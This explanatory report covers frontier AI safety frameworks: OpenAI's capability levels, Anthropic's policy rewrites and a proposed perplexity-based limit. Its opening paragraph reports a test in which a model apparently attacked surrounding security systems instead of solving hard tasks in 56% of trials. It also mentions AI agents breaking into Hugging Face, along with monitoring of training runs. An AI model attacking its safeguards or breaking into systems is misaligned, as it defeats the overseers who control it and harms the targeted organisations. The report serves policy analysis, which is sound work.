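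Capability levels rank models by what they can do, but risk also depends on what they tend to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, so it behaved better on this measure despite its Critical rating. This is only one test, though, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) OpenAI said it was holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

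The incident shows that serious harm can occur below the top level. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated Critical, wasn't involved, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models below that level. Under the framework, only Critical models had to have safeguards against severe harm during development. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In effect, it now applies part of the Critical requirement to less capable models.

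### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic had doubts about grouping capabilities into levels even before its 2026 rewrite. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in AI research, so assigning the two thresholds to the same level would be arbitrary.

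In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic went further and stopped listing the exact safeguards that future capabilities would require, because it had found such lists too rigid. It now sets out what a developer would have to argue convincingly, for example that its model won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as finding the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports that the uncertainty is particularly large in biology.

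The definitions can be hard to apply, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, with automated research plausibly among the causes. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the speed would mean two normal years of growth in one, or 81-fold. On the ECI, the frontier's recent gain of 15 points a year would become about 30, which should be noticeable within months. The cause would be much harder to establish. Progress on the ECI already almost doubled in speed around 2024, and reasoning models are a more likely explanation for that than automated research.

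Anthropic revised this threshold twice between February and July 2026. The July version specifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down by as much, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges that this has been difficult to define workably.

More flexible arguments make it easier for a company to persuade itself that a risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable after the fact, which limits set in advance can prevent. They also noted that limits on estimated risk give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires a full outside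 review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic thinks that independent bodies should ultimately judge such arguments.

The rewrite also weakened the commitment to stop. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, and says it may pause in other cases, so Transformer's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*, overstates the change. But the new promise is harder for outsiders to enforce, because they would have to know how far behind Anthropic's competitors are.

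Critics have also found gaps in OpenAI's more fixed system. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it covers only specific, measurable risks that someone has already named. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the cyber thresholds and the lack of a worked-out response to Critical capabilities. The complaint about Critical capabilities looks fair in hindsight, because OpenAI was still designing security requirements for Astra after finding that the model might be Critical. Google likewise leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches the relevant level. An if-then commitment is weaker when the company hasn't decided what it will do if the condition is met, although safeguards chosen years in advance could easily be wrong.

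### A proposed limit based on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed setting shared limits on perplexity, a continuous measure that developers already track. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the loss, so these limits would be thresholds on the loss curve.

On OpenAI's main test set, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki associates these small improvements with fluent conversation, useful step-by-step reasoning and, most recently, major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

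Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit just above that range would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers should have to show they can monitor their models before going past the first limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not propose a value or a date for that limit.

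Loss has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects better algorithms and data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a much better measure than compute alone.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. The most serious is that reasoning before answering greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its measured loss. A limit on loss would have missed most of the gain in ability from the first reasoning models, and it would encourage developers to keep improving their models in ways that don't lower loss. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. As models approach it, a small improvement in loss may bring a large gain in ability, so limits set at equal intervals of loss would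 allow larger and larger gains in ability between one limit and the next.

According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. The second objection matters more for a shared limit, because companies use different test texts and may divide them into tokens differently. An independent body could solve much of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. It would need access to the version of each model that exists straight after pre-training, which developers often don't release.
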